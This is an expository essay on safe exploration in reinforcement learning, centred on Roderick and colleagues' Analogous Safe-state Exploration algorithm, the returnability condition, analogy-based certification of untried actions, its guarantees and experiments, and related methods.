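The full safe set, Z_safe, contains every state-action pair from which some policy returns to Z₀ with probability 1 and without any negative reward on the way. This requirement is called *returnability*. The safe-optimal policy is the best policy, from the starting state, among those that never leave Z_safe. The agent knows Z₀ in advance, but not Z_safe.

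### Why the agent must be able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel introduced the idea of defining safety by the agent's ability to return. Suppose somebody may recall the agent to its home state at a random time, as a pilot recalls a helicopter that is low on fuel. A policy is safe at level 0.95 if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least 0.95.

A single return policy has to work, with that probability, across the environments the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a place that certainly has a route home, but the agent thinks either of two routes is equally likely to be the right one. Going there is unsafe because the agent would not know which route to take. They also prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their own algorithm imposes a stricter condition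 that is easy to compute, so it may exclude some safe policies.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue against defining safety by sets of state-action pairs because safety depends on how often the agent takes a risk. At a safety level of 0.8, an agent can take a 10% risk twice (0.9² = 0.81) but not three times (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), so the risky action is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Roderick and colleagues later defined safety by such sets, but the objection does not apply to their definition because every action in a safe set has zero risk, so repeating these actions adds no risk.

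But Moldovan and Abbeel's second objection does apply. They rejected requiring return to be certain as too restrictive for most environments, where there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. If every step on the high rope carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, no step on it would belong to Z_safe.

Their own solution guarantees safety only for each step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes this guarantee as probabilistic safety at every time step. Their algorithm replans after every action and applies the same safety level each time, so the level does not limit the risk over a long run.

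### Safe islands

Roderick and colleagues use the idea of a *safe island* to explain why an agent that can stay safe where it is may still need a way back. They define a safe island as a safe set from which the agent knows no safe way back, and they distinguish two kinds.

A *true* safe island has no safe way back. The safe-optimal policy could not leave the island either, so an agent stuck there can still be near-optimal.

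A *false* safe island has a safe exit, but the agent has not established that the exit is safe. Suppose the reward is 0.1 per step on the island and 1 per step outside. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth nearly 100. An ordinary PAC-MDP algorithm would try the exit, but a safe one is not allowed to until it has certified the exit by practising on something similar, which a small island may not contain. In that case, the agent stays nearly 90 below the benchmark at every step forever, which violates any polynomial limit on mistakes. So the agent must establish a way back before it enters the island.

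Besides requiring the agent to check for a return path, Roderick and colleagues build returnability into the benchmark. If Z_safe included true safe islands, the safe-optimal policy might go to one, and the agent would have to go there too to match that policy. It would then need to tell true islands from false ones by examining every possible way back from every island, which Roderick and colleagues consider too demanding in many practical settings.

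In some problems, no algorithm could satisfy the criterion. In the Heaven or Hell problem, suppose Hell gives a reward of −1 per step and a third action keeps the agent where it is for a reward of 0. If Heaven counted as part of Z_safe, the benchmark would go straight there. An agent that stayed put would fall short of the benchmark at every step, and one that moved would have at least an even chance of ending up in Hell in one of the two possible worlds.

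With returnability, Z_safe contains only the third action. An agent that never moves satisfies the criterion, although Heaven is worth 99. Likewise, if the robot can safely cross a rope in only one direction, the far building is outside Z_safe, however good it is. An operation that permanently cures a patient is also outside Z_safe if the initial safe set contains only states from before the operation.

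## How can an analogy certify an action the agent has never tried?

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent's data fit two worlds equally well, and each world makes a different action ruinous. An *analogy* is information that tells such worlds apart. If somebody tells a robot that a step on the high rope works much as the same step does on the practice rope, the robot can rule out, without leaving the practice rope, a world in which practice steps hold and high ones fail. Roderick and colleagues turned this idea into a test that an agent can run itself. An untried action passes if the agent can infer from its practice data, with a small chance of error, every state the action could lead to, and all of those states are safe.

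### The matching map and the distance bound

The designer supplies a map, α, and a distance bound, Δ. Take an untried pair (s, a) and a practised pair (s̃, ã). For every next state s′ of the untried pair, α gives the state that plays the same part for the practised pair. The full notation is α(s, a, s′, s̃, ã), because the match depends on both pairs, but α(s′) will do as shorthand. Δ is an upper limit on how much the matched probabilities differ in total:

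Σ_{s′} |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ((s, a), (s̃, ã)).

The left-hand side is an L1 distance, taken after α matches up the outcomes. Without this matching, the distance between a step on the practice rope and a step on the high rope would be 2, the largest possible value, even if the ropes were identical. This is because a step on the practice rope never ends on the high one.

For a small example, let each rope have three positions. A robot that falls off the practice rope lands on a mat, and one that falls off the real rope is in the air, which makes eight states in all. The map α swaps the ropes, so it matches "real, 2" with "practice, 2" and "in the air" with "on the mat". The robot takes a step forward from position 1:

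| Outcome | Practice rope, true probability | Practice rope, share of 80,000 tries | Real rope, true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still at position 1 | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.11 |
| Position 2 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| Position 3 | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.19 |
| Off the rope | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true probabilities differ by 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.02, so any Δ of at least 0.02 is valid. The designer doesn't know these probabilities and has to choose Δ from general knowledge of ropes, say 0.025. In Roderick and colleagues' version of the example, the ropes behave identically and Δ is 0.

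The inequality does not include rewards, so α matches the mat with the air even though the mat has a reward of 0 and the air has a reward of −1. The agent already knows the rewards and uses the analogy only to learn where a step can lead. It can therefore learn from a harmless fall onto the mat that an analogous step into the air could be fatal.

An analogy can link state-action pairs that are not identical. In Roderick and colleagues' grid-world experiments, α shifts coordinates, so slipping one cell to the left from one position corresponds to slipping one cell to the left from another. In their platform game, a jump from concrete always starts with an upward speed of 2, a jump from sand with a speed of 1, and a jump from ice with either speed, with equal probability. Two jumps count as analogous only if they start from the same kind of surface. For unrelated state-action pairs, the designer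 can match every outcome to a dummy state and set Δ to 1, which is too large for the agent to learn anything from the comparison.

### Carrying an interval across

Suppose the agent has tried the pair (s̃, ã) n times. It has the observed frequencies T̂(s̃, ã, ·) and a confidence interval of width w around them, computed with the same formula that MBIE uses. It gets an interval for an untried pair as follows.

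1. For each practised pair, it adds that pair's width w to the Δ between that pair and the untried one.
2. It picks the practised pair with the smallest total.
3. It takes T̂(s̃, ã, α(s′)) as its estimate of T(s, a, s′), for every s′.
4. It gives this estimate the width w + Δ.

If the agent has data of its own on (s, a) and they give a narrower interval, it uses those instead. (The published pseudocode omits Δ from the line that stores the new width. The line that picks the pair includes it, and the safety proof depends on the sum.)

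The new interval is correct because of the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For each next state s′,

|T(s, a, s′) − T̂(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| + |T(s̃, ã, α(s′)) − T̂(s̃, ã, α(s′))|.

Summed over all s′, the first terms on the right are at most Δ, by the definition of the analogy, and the second terms are at most w, as long as the practice interval contains the true values. So the estimate is within w + Δ of the truth.

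The last step requires α to match different states to different states, a condition that the published definition leaves out. If α matched two next states to the same practice outcome, the error in that outcome would count twice. Swapping ropes and shifting coordinates both meet this condition.

Whenever the practice interval is right, the transferred interval is right too, so the agent doesn't have to set aside any more of its allowance δ, however many untried pairs it covers this way.

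In the example, with eight states and a failure chance of 10⁻⁶ per interval, 80,000 practice steps give w ≈ 0.022. Adding Δ = 0.025 gives a width of 0.047 for the step on the real rope. The real probabilities in the table differ from the practice frequencies by 0.018, which is within this width. More practice would shrink w, but the total width cannot fall below Δ.

### Which outcomes are possible

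A safe set must be closed, so safety depends on which next states are possible, not on how probable they are. The *support* of a state-action pair is the set of next states with non-zero probability, and the agent has to get this set exactly right.

A confidence interval alone cannot rule out a fall. In the example, the estimated chance of falling off the real rope is 0, but an interval of width 0.047 still allows a chance of up to about 2.3%. (The limit is half the width because the width counts any misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added.) More practice lowers this limit, but never to 0. After a million steps without a fall, the chance of one could still be one in ten million.

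Roderick and colleagues close the gap with the minimum transition probability τ, a known lower bound on the probability of any outcome that can happen. Every finite MDP has such a bound because it has finitely many transition probabilities, but the designer must know one. If τ = 0.1, a fall from the real rope is either impossible or has a probability of at least 10%, so an upper limit of 2.3% means that it is impossible.

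The general result is that if the total width w + Δ is below τ/2, the agent's estimate of an outcome's probability is positive exactly when the outcome is possible. For τ = 0.1, this condition requires w + Δ to be below 0.05.

Suppose an outcome of the untried pair is impossible. Since Δ is below 0.05, the matching practice outcome has a probability below 0.05. No possible outcome has a probability that low, so the practice outcome is impossible too. The agent has therefore never seen it and carries over an estimate of exactly 0.

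Now suppose the outcome is possible, so its probability is at least 0.1. The matching practice outcome then has a probability above 0.05. It is therefore possible too, so its probability is also at least 0.1. Since w is below 0.05, the observed frequency is above 0.05, and the agent carries over a positive estimate.

Knowing which outcomes are possible keeps the agent from overlooking a way to fall, and knowing which are impossible keeps it from refusing good steps. Shi and colleagues guard against both errors by giving their agent the list of possible next states. Roderick and colleagues' agent can work out that list by practising, provided it has α, Δ and τ.

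In the example, the agent concludes that a step forward from position 1 of the real rope can only end at position 1, 2 or 3. The step is safe only if the agent also has a safe way to continue from each of those positions. The test can also rule an action out. Suppose the robot tries leaping from position 1 to position 3 of the practice rope and lands on the mat in 15% of tries. Once the total width is below 0.05, the robot knows that the same leap on the real rope can end in the air, even though it has never tried that leap.

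### The price in practice steps

Setting w + Δ equal to τ/2 and solving the interval formula for the number of tries gives

n = 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) + ln(1/δ_T)] / (τ/2 − Δ)².

With 100 states and δ_T = 10⁻⁶, the numerator is 166.3, as in the MBIE calculation. The agent then needs roughly the following number of practice steps for one untried pair:

| Difference allowed by the analogy | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
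|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0 | 66,500 | 6.65 million |
| Δ = τ/8 | 118,000 | 11.8 million |
| Δ = τ/4 | 266,000 | 26.6 million |
| Δ = 3τ/8 | 1.06 million | 106 million |

At one step per second, 66,500 steps take about 18 hours, 266,000 take three days and 26.6 million take ten months. An analogy with Δ = τ/4 takes four times as many steps as an exact one, because it uses up half of the permitted width. At Δ = τ/2, no amount of practice is enough. Roderick and colleagues' optimality guarantee assumes that a practice pair with Δ of at most τ/4 is available wherever the agent has to extend its safe set, so at τ = 0.1 the 266,000 steps would always be enough.

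The amount of practice required grows with 1/τ², so both columns differ by a factor of a hundred. If the rarest outcome on the rope had a probability of one in 10,000, an exact analogy would take 66.5 billion practice steps, or about 2,100 years.

Most of these tries go toward estimating probabilities, which the safety test doesn't need. To learn the support of a practice pair, the agent only has to see each possible outcome once. With τ = 0.1 there are at most ten possible outcomes, and the chance that a given one fails to appear in n tries is at most 0.9ⁿ. By the union bound, 153 tries are enough to see them all with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶. If Δ is below τ, the analogous pair has the same support, because every possible outcome has probability at least τ. With τ = 0.01, about 1,830 tries are enough, compared with 6.65 million for estimating the probabilities.

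The wider practice is still useful, because Roderick and colleagues' agent uses the same intervals to plan, and planning needs the probabilities. Long practice also gives the agent more chances to see a rare outcome if the designer has set τ too high. In their theorem, the required accuracy is the smallest of τ, ε(1−γ)² and a term that depends on travel times. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, ε(1−γ)² is 0.0001, far below a τ of 0.1, so a test of the support that needs less practice would not improve the worst-case bound, but it would let the robot onto the real rope much earlier.

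### Older measures of similarity

Researchers had been using similarity in reinforcement learning since the 1990s, to learn faster or to plan with fewer states. Some of their measures limit how much the dynamics (transition probabilities) of two situations can differ, as Δ does, while others limit only the difference in value.

Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003), in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, define a distance between state-action pairs. They assume that m tries of pairs within a given radius of (s, a) are enough to predict the next state from (s, a), with an L1 error no larger than the radius. They take as given a routine that makes this prediction, which plays the same role as α in the ropes example. The number of steps their algorithm, Metric-E3, needs to explore depends on how many neighbourhoods of that radius it takes to cover the pairs, not on the number of states. In a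 maze, for example, an agent with a camera can predict its movements anywhere it can see, so it needs to consider only as many places as can all be out of sight of one another, even if the maze has infinitely many positions.

This bound on dynamics could support a safety test if combined with a minimum transition probability, but Kakade and colleagues designed Metric-E3 to explore faster. It moves randomly until it reaches a state where it can predict the outcome of some action, then seeks out the state-action pairs it can't predict, so it would fail in a setting where one wrong move is fatal.

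The closest precedent is *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence* (Asadi, Talebi and colleagues, 2019), which compares state-action pairs by sorting each pair's outcomes from most to least likely and taking the L1 distance between the sorted probabilities. Moving up from one cell of a grid can then be equivalent to moving right from another, and a chain of states may have only six classes of pairs, however long it is. An agent that knows the classes, and the order of outcomes in each pair, can pool its data within a class. Ten equivalent practice pairs with 6,650 tries each count as 66,500 tries, whereas Roderick and colleagues' agent relies on the best single pair. Pooling reduces the regret bound by a factor of √(|S||A|/C), where C is the number of classes. With 300 pairs in six classes, the factor is about seven.

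Sorting alone doesn't help with an untried action. From sorting, the robot might learn that a leap has one outcome with probability 0.15, but not whether that outcome is position 2 or a fall. When Asadi and colleagues' agent doesn't know the order in advance, it estimates the order from the state-action pair's own data, and an untried pair has none. α supplies the missing information.

Work on planning aimed instead to shrink an MDP until it was small enough to solve. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that divides the states into blocks whose members behave alike and builds a smaller MDP from the blocks. The usual criterion for merging is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each class of bisimilar states.

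Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this criterion is fragile, because a tiny change in an estimated probability can separate two states that are practically the same. They replace it with a distance d that is 0 for bisimilar states and grows smoothly with the differences in rewards and transitions. With the weights they suggest, their theorem is

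(1−γ) |V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

This limits how much the best achievable value can differ between two states, which is what matters when merging them for planning, but it is a poor guide to safety. In the earlier example of a robot that earns 1 for each step it stays on the rope, the distance d between never falling and having a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at every step is only about 0.0098 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ferns and colleagues also compute d from the transition probabilities of a known MDP, and an agent that knew those would not need an analogy.

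A *homomorphism* between MDPs is more flexible because it matches actions as well as states. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden) uses a cross-shaped world of 25 states with a reward at the centre. Going south in the northern arm is equivalent to going north in the southern arm, and the method shrinks the world to six or seven states. The theorems again concern value, limiting how much a policy computed in the smaller MDP loses when it is carried back to the original. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel and colleagues, 2017) likewise gives guarantees on the quality of behaviour for four ways of merging nearly identical states.

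Bisimulation and homomorphisms also require matching rewards, which rules out the comparison the robot needs between the practice rope and the real one. If some action at position 1 can end in a fall, position 1 on the practice rope is not bisimilar to position 1 on the real rope, because a fall carries no penalty on the practice rope and a penalty of 1 on the real one.

### Why the agent does not merge similar states

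Roderick and colleagues give a separate reason for not grouping states into classes. Similarity often fades with distance, and then the classes have no natural boundaries. Suppose a rope sags, and Δ between two steps on it grows by 0.01 for every metre between them. With a limit of 0.025, practice at 4 metres provides evidence for untried steps between 1.5 and 6.5 metres, and practice at 6 metres provides it for those between 3.5 and 8.5. A step at 5 metres can use evidence from either. If the agent instead put any two steps within the limit of each other into the same class, the whole rope would become one class, and on a 50-metre rope the two ends differ by up to 0.5.

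Kakade and colleagues describe a problem with drawing boundaries between classes of positions. Where three classes meet at a corner, an agent that moves towards the corner may end up in one neighbouring class or another, depending on where in its own class it started. The class alone doesn't determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the merged model isn't an MDP.

An agent that uses pairwise analogies avoids this problem because it keeps every state separate and shares only the data. However, its planning problem stays as large as before. Kakade and colleagues also leave the planning problem at full size, and assume that the agent has a planning routine that can handle it.

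## How does Analogous Safe-state Exploration work, and what has been shown for it?

An analogy can show that a particular untried step is safe. To cross the real rope, a robot must also choose which steps to certify, what to practise for them, and when to stop practising. Roderick and colleagues built *Analogous Safe-state Exploration* (ASE) to make these choices. They presented it in April 2021 with a proof that it meets the Safe-PAC-MDP criterion and experiments in two simulated worlds.

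### Three sets and three policies

ASE keeps three sets of state-action pairs and updates them as data come in:

- The *certified set* starts as the initial safe set Z₀ and grows. The robot never takes an action from outside it.
- The *goal path* holds every pair the robot might take if it followed its most promising plan from the starting state. ASE makes this plan optimistically, much as MBIE does, so the path can run through pairs that the robot has never tried.
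- The *exploration set* holds certified pairs that the robot should practise, because their outcomes would help to certify the goal path.

At every step, ASE picks one of three policies to move the robot. The *goal policy* carries out the plan, the *explore policy* moves the robot toward the exploration set, and the *switch policy* moves it from wherever it is toward the goal path.

1. If any of the goal path lies outside the certified set, it uses the explore policy.
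2. If the whole path is certified but the robot is somewhere else, it uses the switch policy.
3. Otherwise it uses the goal policy.

An MBIE agent follows its optimistic plan immediately and learns from the result whether the plan was good. ASE first uses the same sort of plan to decide what to practise for, and follows it only after certifying every state-action pair in it as safe.

### A first plan for the ropes

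This example adds a platform to the two ropes with three positions each, the mat and the air. From the platform, the robot can step onto position 1 of either rope. On a rope, it can step forward, step back or leap two positions. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching position 3 of the real rope and −1 for being in the air. After a fall from the practice rope, the robot climbs from the mat back to the platform. Z₀ contains everything the robot can do on the platform, the practice rope and the mat, except stepping from the platform onto the real rope.

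At the start the robot has no data, so its intervals allow any action to lead anywhere, and even standing still on the platform could take it to the far side. A little practice rules out plans like that, and the plan that then looks best is to step onto the real rope and leap from position 1 to position 3. The first state-action pair on this goal path is already outside the certified set, so ASE uses the explore policy and the robot stays off the real rope.

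Suppose, as before, that the minimum transition probability τ is 0.1 and the designer has set Δ to 0.025. The robot can determine which outcomes of an untried pair are possible once the pair's total interval width is below 0.05. With nine states and a failure chance of 10⁻⁶ per interval, reaching that width takes about 64,000 tries of the matching practice pair, or 18 hours at one try per second.

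### How the certified set grows

After new data arrive, ASE recomputes the certified set. It first collects the *candidates*, which are all uncertified pairs with a reward of at least 0 and a total width below τ/2. It then prunes them in three loops.

1. The *reachability* loop keeps a candidate only if the robot could get to it from the certified set by way of other candidates.
2. The *return* loop keeps a candidate only if at least one of its possible outcomes lies on a route back to the certified set through pairs that are still in the running.
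3. The *closedness* loop removes a candidate if any of its possible outcomes is a state in which the robot has no surviving or certified action.

ASE repeats all three until a full round removes nothing, and adds the survivors to the certified set. Say the robot has practised stepping onto the rope and all three actions at position 1, each often enough, but nothing at positions 2 and 3. There are then four candidates:

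| Untried pair | Possible next states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, step onto the real rope | Real 1 | Certified |
| Real 1, step back | Platform, real 1 | Certified |
| Real 1, step forward | Real 1, real 2, real 3 | Removed by the closedness loop |
| Real 1, leap | Real 3, in the air | Removed by the return loop |

The leap fails the return test because the robot has no candidate action at position 3 or in the air. The forward step passes that test, since the robot might stay at position 1 and then step back, but it fails the closedness test because the robot might also end up at position 2, where it doesn't yet know any safe action.

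The loops have to repeat because each removal can invalidate an earlier result. For example, if the only way back from a ledge is a step that the closedness loop has just removed, the pairs that lead to the ledge must be removed too, and finding them takes another round. The process always ends because every round except the last removes at least one candidate.

The return loop checks for only one good outcome, but together with the closedness loop it ensures that the robot gets back with probability 1, as returnability requires. Every surviving pair has some chance of making progress towards home, and every other outcome leaves the robot at a state with a surviving action, so the robot can keep trying. With τ = 0.1 and a route home of three steps, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.001, so the chance of still being out after 10,000 attempts is at most about 0.00005, and it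 tends to zero with further attempts.

The reachability loop keeps the certified set connected, so that the robot can travel between any two states in it. The limit on mistakes depends on this connectedness. The loop doesn't affect safety, because a state-action pair poses no danger if the robot can't reach it.

### Choosing what to practise

ASE has the robot practise only what the path to the goal requires, rather than practise everything it has access to and see what becomes certifiable. ASE identifies what to practise with a *breadth-first search*, which looks at everything one step away before anything two steps away.

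The search starts at the *edge*, the uncertified pairs on the goal path that start from a certified state. Here, the edge is stepping from the platform onto the real rope. ASE looks for practice pairs that are analogous to this step (Δ at most τ/4) and still need more tries. It finds one, stepping onto the practice rope, which the robot then does 64,000 times.

The robot now knows that the step onto the real rope always ends at position 1. It still can't certify the step, because it has no certified action at position 1. More practice at the edge would be useless, so the search expands to all the actions available at position 1 of the real rope. The robot then practises stepping forward, stepping back and leaping from position 1 of the practice rope.

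The leap drops out of the plan after about 500 practice leaps. The robot falls onto the mat in 15% of them, but until then the interval is wider than 0.30, so the optimistic model can still treat the leap as never ending in a fall. After that the model must include some risk, walking looks better, and the goal path changes to a series of forward steps. A risky action with a larger payoff might stay in the plan, so ASE also keeps a list of ruled-out pairs that the planner may not use. When the search runs out of layers without finding anything worth practising, ASE adds the edge pair to the list and plans again.

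Once the robot has practised the actions at position 1 well, the certified set grows as the table shows. The edge is now the forward step from position 1. The robot already knows that step's outcomes, so the search continues to positions 2 and 3. After the robot has practised there too, the pruning loops keep the forward steps as well as the steps back, and the whole goal path is certified. The robot may well be at the far end of the practice rope by then, so the switch policy takes it back to the platform. Under the goal policy, the robot then takes the first step onto the real rope.

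This takes at most ten practice pairs, so about a week at one try per second, not counting travel between pairs. The robot keeps learning on the real rope, where every step adds data about that rope. If the new data change the best-looking plan so that it leaves the certified set, the robot goes back to practising.

### The theorem

The theorem holds for any ε and δ between 0 and 1. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards, that Z₀ is a safe set inside which the agent can get from any state to any other, that α, Δ and τ are correct, that a practice pair with Δ of at most τ/4 exists wherever the certified set has to grow, and that travel within safe territory takes a limited time. Under those assumptions, with probability at least 1−δ:

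- the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs;
- the number of steps at which it is more than ε worse than the safe-optimal policy is at most a constant times

H · m · |S||A| · (1/(ε(1−γ))) · ln(1/δ).

Two of these quantities need explaining. H is at least the travel time H_com from the Safe-PAC-MDP criterion, and also long enough for discounting to make later rewards unimportant. The number m is the count of tries after which ASE stops recording data on a pair, and it is about

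|S|/η² + (1/η²) ln(|S||A|/η),

where η is the accuracy that the theorem needs, the smallest of τ, ε(1−γ)² and the term that depends on travel times.

Nearly every step the robot spends practising on the low rope is a "mistake" in the sense of the second promise, because the robot gets no reward while practising, whereas the safe-optimal policy would already be crossing. The polynomial bound on mistakes has to include these steps.

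Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and there are 100 states. Then ε(1−γ)² is 10⁻⁵. If neither τ nor the travel term is smaller than that, η is 10⁻⁵ and |S|/η² is 10¹², so m is about 10¹² tries per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. At one try per second, that would take about 32,000 years for a single pair. If the travel term were about three times smaller than 10⁻⁵, m would rise to about 10¹³.

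Almost none of this comes from the safety requirement. The safety test needed 64,000 tries per state-action pair in the rope example, and 266,000 with 100 states and the same τ and Δ. The rest are needed to predict long-run reward to within ε, because small errors in the probabilities add up over hundreds of steps. ASE can certify pairs as safe before they have been tried m times, so a robot could be crossing the real rope after days or weeks, while the theorem still allowed for thousands of years of mistakes.

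With three actions and H = 100, the bound on the number of mistakes is 3 × 10¹⁹. The MBIE bound for the same numbers is also 3 × 10¹⁹, because the two formulas are the same when H = 1/(1−γ) and η = ε(1−γ)². So as long as the agent can get around quickly, adding safety increases the worst-case bound by at most constant and logarithmic factors. But the MBIE bound is very loose: for an agent that ignores safety, Ma and Lee's newer theorem gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ with these numbers, roughly a billion times fewer. This suggests that most of the 3 × 10¹⁹ comes from the style of proof, so it is a poor guide to how slowly ASE learns.

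Roderick and colleagues prove that Analogous Safe-state Exploration makes a polynomial number of mistakes, which is all the Safe-PAC-MDP criterion requires, but they give no matching lower bound. Their claim that guiding exploration towards the goal speeds up learning is supported only by experiments.

### Why the robot never falls

The safety half of the proof starts from the event that every confidence interval contains the true value at all times, which has probability at least 1 − δ/2. Given this event, the rest of the safety argument is deterministic.

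Every candidate has a total width below τ/2, so the robot's list of possible next states is exactly right. This means the pruning loops use the correct next states, even though the estimated probabilities are still off by a few per cent. Any set left after the loops has no negative rewards, contains an action for every state it can lead to, and has a way home from every state. Adding it to a safe set therefore gives a larger safe set.

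The proof is then by induction. Z₀ is safe by assumption, each enlargement preserves safety, and all three policies choose only from the certified set. A robot in a certified state therefore takes a certified action and arrives in another certified state.

This argument does not depend on how good the plan is. Even if the optimistic model is badly wrong about state-action pairs outside the known safe set, the only consequence is wasted exploration.

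### Why the robot does not practise forever

The second half of the argument requires the estimated value of ASE's optimistic plan to be at least the true value of the safe-optimal policy. MBIE met this requirement automatically because the true MDP was among those it could choose from. ASE also excludes certain state-action pairs from planning, and the argument would fail if the safe-optimal policy needed one of them.

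If the assumptions hold, ASE rules out only state-action pairs outside Z_safe, which the safe-optimal policy never uses. It rules out a pair only when its search finds nothing left to practise that might certify that pair as safe. Under the assumptions, a close enough practice pair exists wherever the certified set has to grow, so a truly safe pair would have been certifiable by then.

It remains to count steps. At any moment the robot is doing one of three things.

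- While it explores, it is heading for a pair that needs more data. Within about H steps it has a reasonable chance of getting there, or of running into some other little-known pair on the way.
- While it switches, the same reasoning applies, with the goal path as the destination.
- While it follows the goal path, the argument is the one for MBIE: a step counts as a mistake only if it has a chance of at least about ε(1−γ) of soon leading to a little-known pair.

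As with MBIE, the agent can visit little-known state-action pairs at most |S||A|m times. The bound is this number times the H/(ε(1−γ)) steps that each visit may take, times a factor of ln(1/δ) to allow for bad luck.

The explore and switch policies each plan with their own discount factor. A low discount factor would give little weight to a destination a hundred steps away, so the theorem sets both factors close enough to 1 that a destination H steps away still matters.

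### Two simulated worlds

The first test world is a grid. The agent starts on an island of safe cells, and strips of dangerous cells separate this island from others, one of which holds the goal. The agent can step to a neighbouring cell or jump two cells, which is enough to clear a strip. In 60% of its moves it slips and lands to one side of its target.

The agent starts with a safe set made up of the starting island and the actions that are certain to keep it there. The distance Δ is 0 between any two pairs with the same action and 1 between all others, and α shifts coordinates. By jumping around in the middle of its island, the agent can learn that a jump may land on the target or to either side of it. It can then work out which jumps across a strip are safe because every possible landing cell is on the next island. A jump from near the end of the shoreline is unsafe if a slip could carry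 the agent past the corner of the opposite island.

The second world is a simple platform game. A state consists of the agent's position and its horizontal and vertical speed. The agent chooses a horizontal speed and whether to jump, but it has no control in the air. The height of a jump depends on whether the surface is concrete, ice or sand. Only a jump from concrete reliably clears the gaps between the islands.

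Here Δ is 0 if the two actions match and the agent is either in the air in both cases or on the same kind of surface in both, and 1 otherwise. The map α shifts the horizontal position and keeps height and speed the same. The agent can therefore certify jumps from concrete anywhere by practicing on the concrete part of the first island.

Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with MBIE, R-Max and ε-greedy, none of which has any protection, and with safe baselines such as Safe R-Max, a version of R-Max that keeps to certified pairs. (An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise a random one. Its ε is the probability of a random action and has nothing to do with the accuracy ε.) They ran five trials. These are the average numbers of unsafe states that the agents reached:

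| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

An agent can reach 5,016 unsafe states only in a simulator, which restarts it after each one. On a real rope, each agent without safety protection would have stopped at its first unsafe state.

ASE also did better than the other safe methods on the second promise, with far fewer steps on which it was more than ε from optimal. The difference probably arises because Safe R-Max explores whatever it can reach inside its safe set, while ASE skips exploration that has no bearing on its route.

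### How much five trials can show

Five trials without an unsafe state are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 45%, because an algorithm that failed in 45% of its runs would still complete five in a row without failure 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Pooling both worlds, generously assuming the same failure rate in each, lowers the limit to 26%. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

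The theorem is far better evidence than the runs that ASE is safe in these worlds. Both worlds satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, because the people who programmed the physics also wrote α and Δ. The runs add some reassurance that the program does what the pseudocode is meant to do.

The test worlds are also easy for this method because their random events are common. On ice, a jump comes out at either speed with probability one half, and slips in the grid happen more often than not, so the agent soon sees everything that can happen. Neither experiment includes a rare event, such as a rope on which one step in 10,000 goes wrong. Δ also takes only the values 0 and 1, so the analogies sort the state-action pairs into distinct classes, such as all jumps from concrete at a given speed. The method uses pairwise analogies instead of classes mainly because similarity often fades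 gradually, and neither experiment tests this.

The speed comparison is more informative because the theorem doesn't predict its result. ASE was faster than the other safe methods in two worlds with quite different dynamics, and the explanation is simple enough that I would be surprised if it applied only to those two. How much faster ASE is elsewhere must depend on how much of the safe territory is irrelevant to the goal.

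### What came after

Later researchers have sought the same two guarantees, no unsafe actions during learning and a near-optimal final policy, mostly by changing what the agent knows beforehand. Roderick's doctoral thesis, *Ensuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms at Training and Deployment* (2023), covers safety both during and after training.

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, replace the analogies with a person who labels actions as safe or unsafe. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs or vacuum up its owner's possessions. ASE's agent can recognize danger but has to learn where its actions lead. The cleaning robot can't tell by itself what is dangerous, so between episodes it asks its owner whether a given action is safe in a state it has already seen.

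SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety rules and discards those that contradict a label. It then rewards the robot for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree about whether some action is safe, but lets it use only policies that every remaining rule approves. It has the new states labelled and repeats the process, and at the end it optimizes the real reward. This resembles ASE's explore policy, which also stays within areas certified as safe while heading to where information is missing.

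SABRE's safety guarantee is stronger in that it holds with certainty, because the labels contain no noise. Only the near-optimality of the final policy is subject to a failure probability. In exchange, the true safety rule must be in the hypothesis class, the labels must be correct, and the robot must have a policy that it knows to be safe everywhere. A robot vacuum can meet the last condition by staying still, but a robot that is losing its balance cannot.

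Yes-or-no labels also carry little information. If the owner has approved one cluster of states and rejected another, the safety of every state in between remains uncertain, whereas measurements of how safe each state is would often let the robot extrapolate. Bennett and colleagues therefore focus largely on limiting the number of questions, and prove that this number grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

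*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work most similar to ASE. It considers robots such as a rover that skids on sand. The robot may enter a state only if the state is safe, the robot can reach it without passing through anything unsafe, and the robot has a guaranteed way back to its initial safe set. The algorithm expands the set of apparently safe states, then removes those that fail either of the other two conditions, which is very similar to ASE's candidates and pruning loops.

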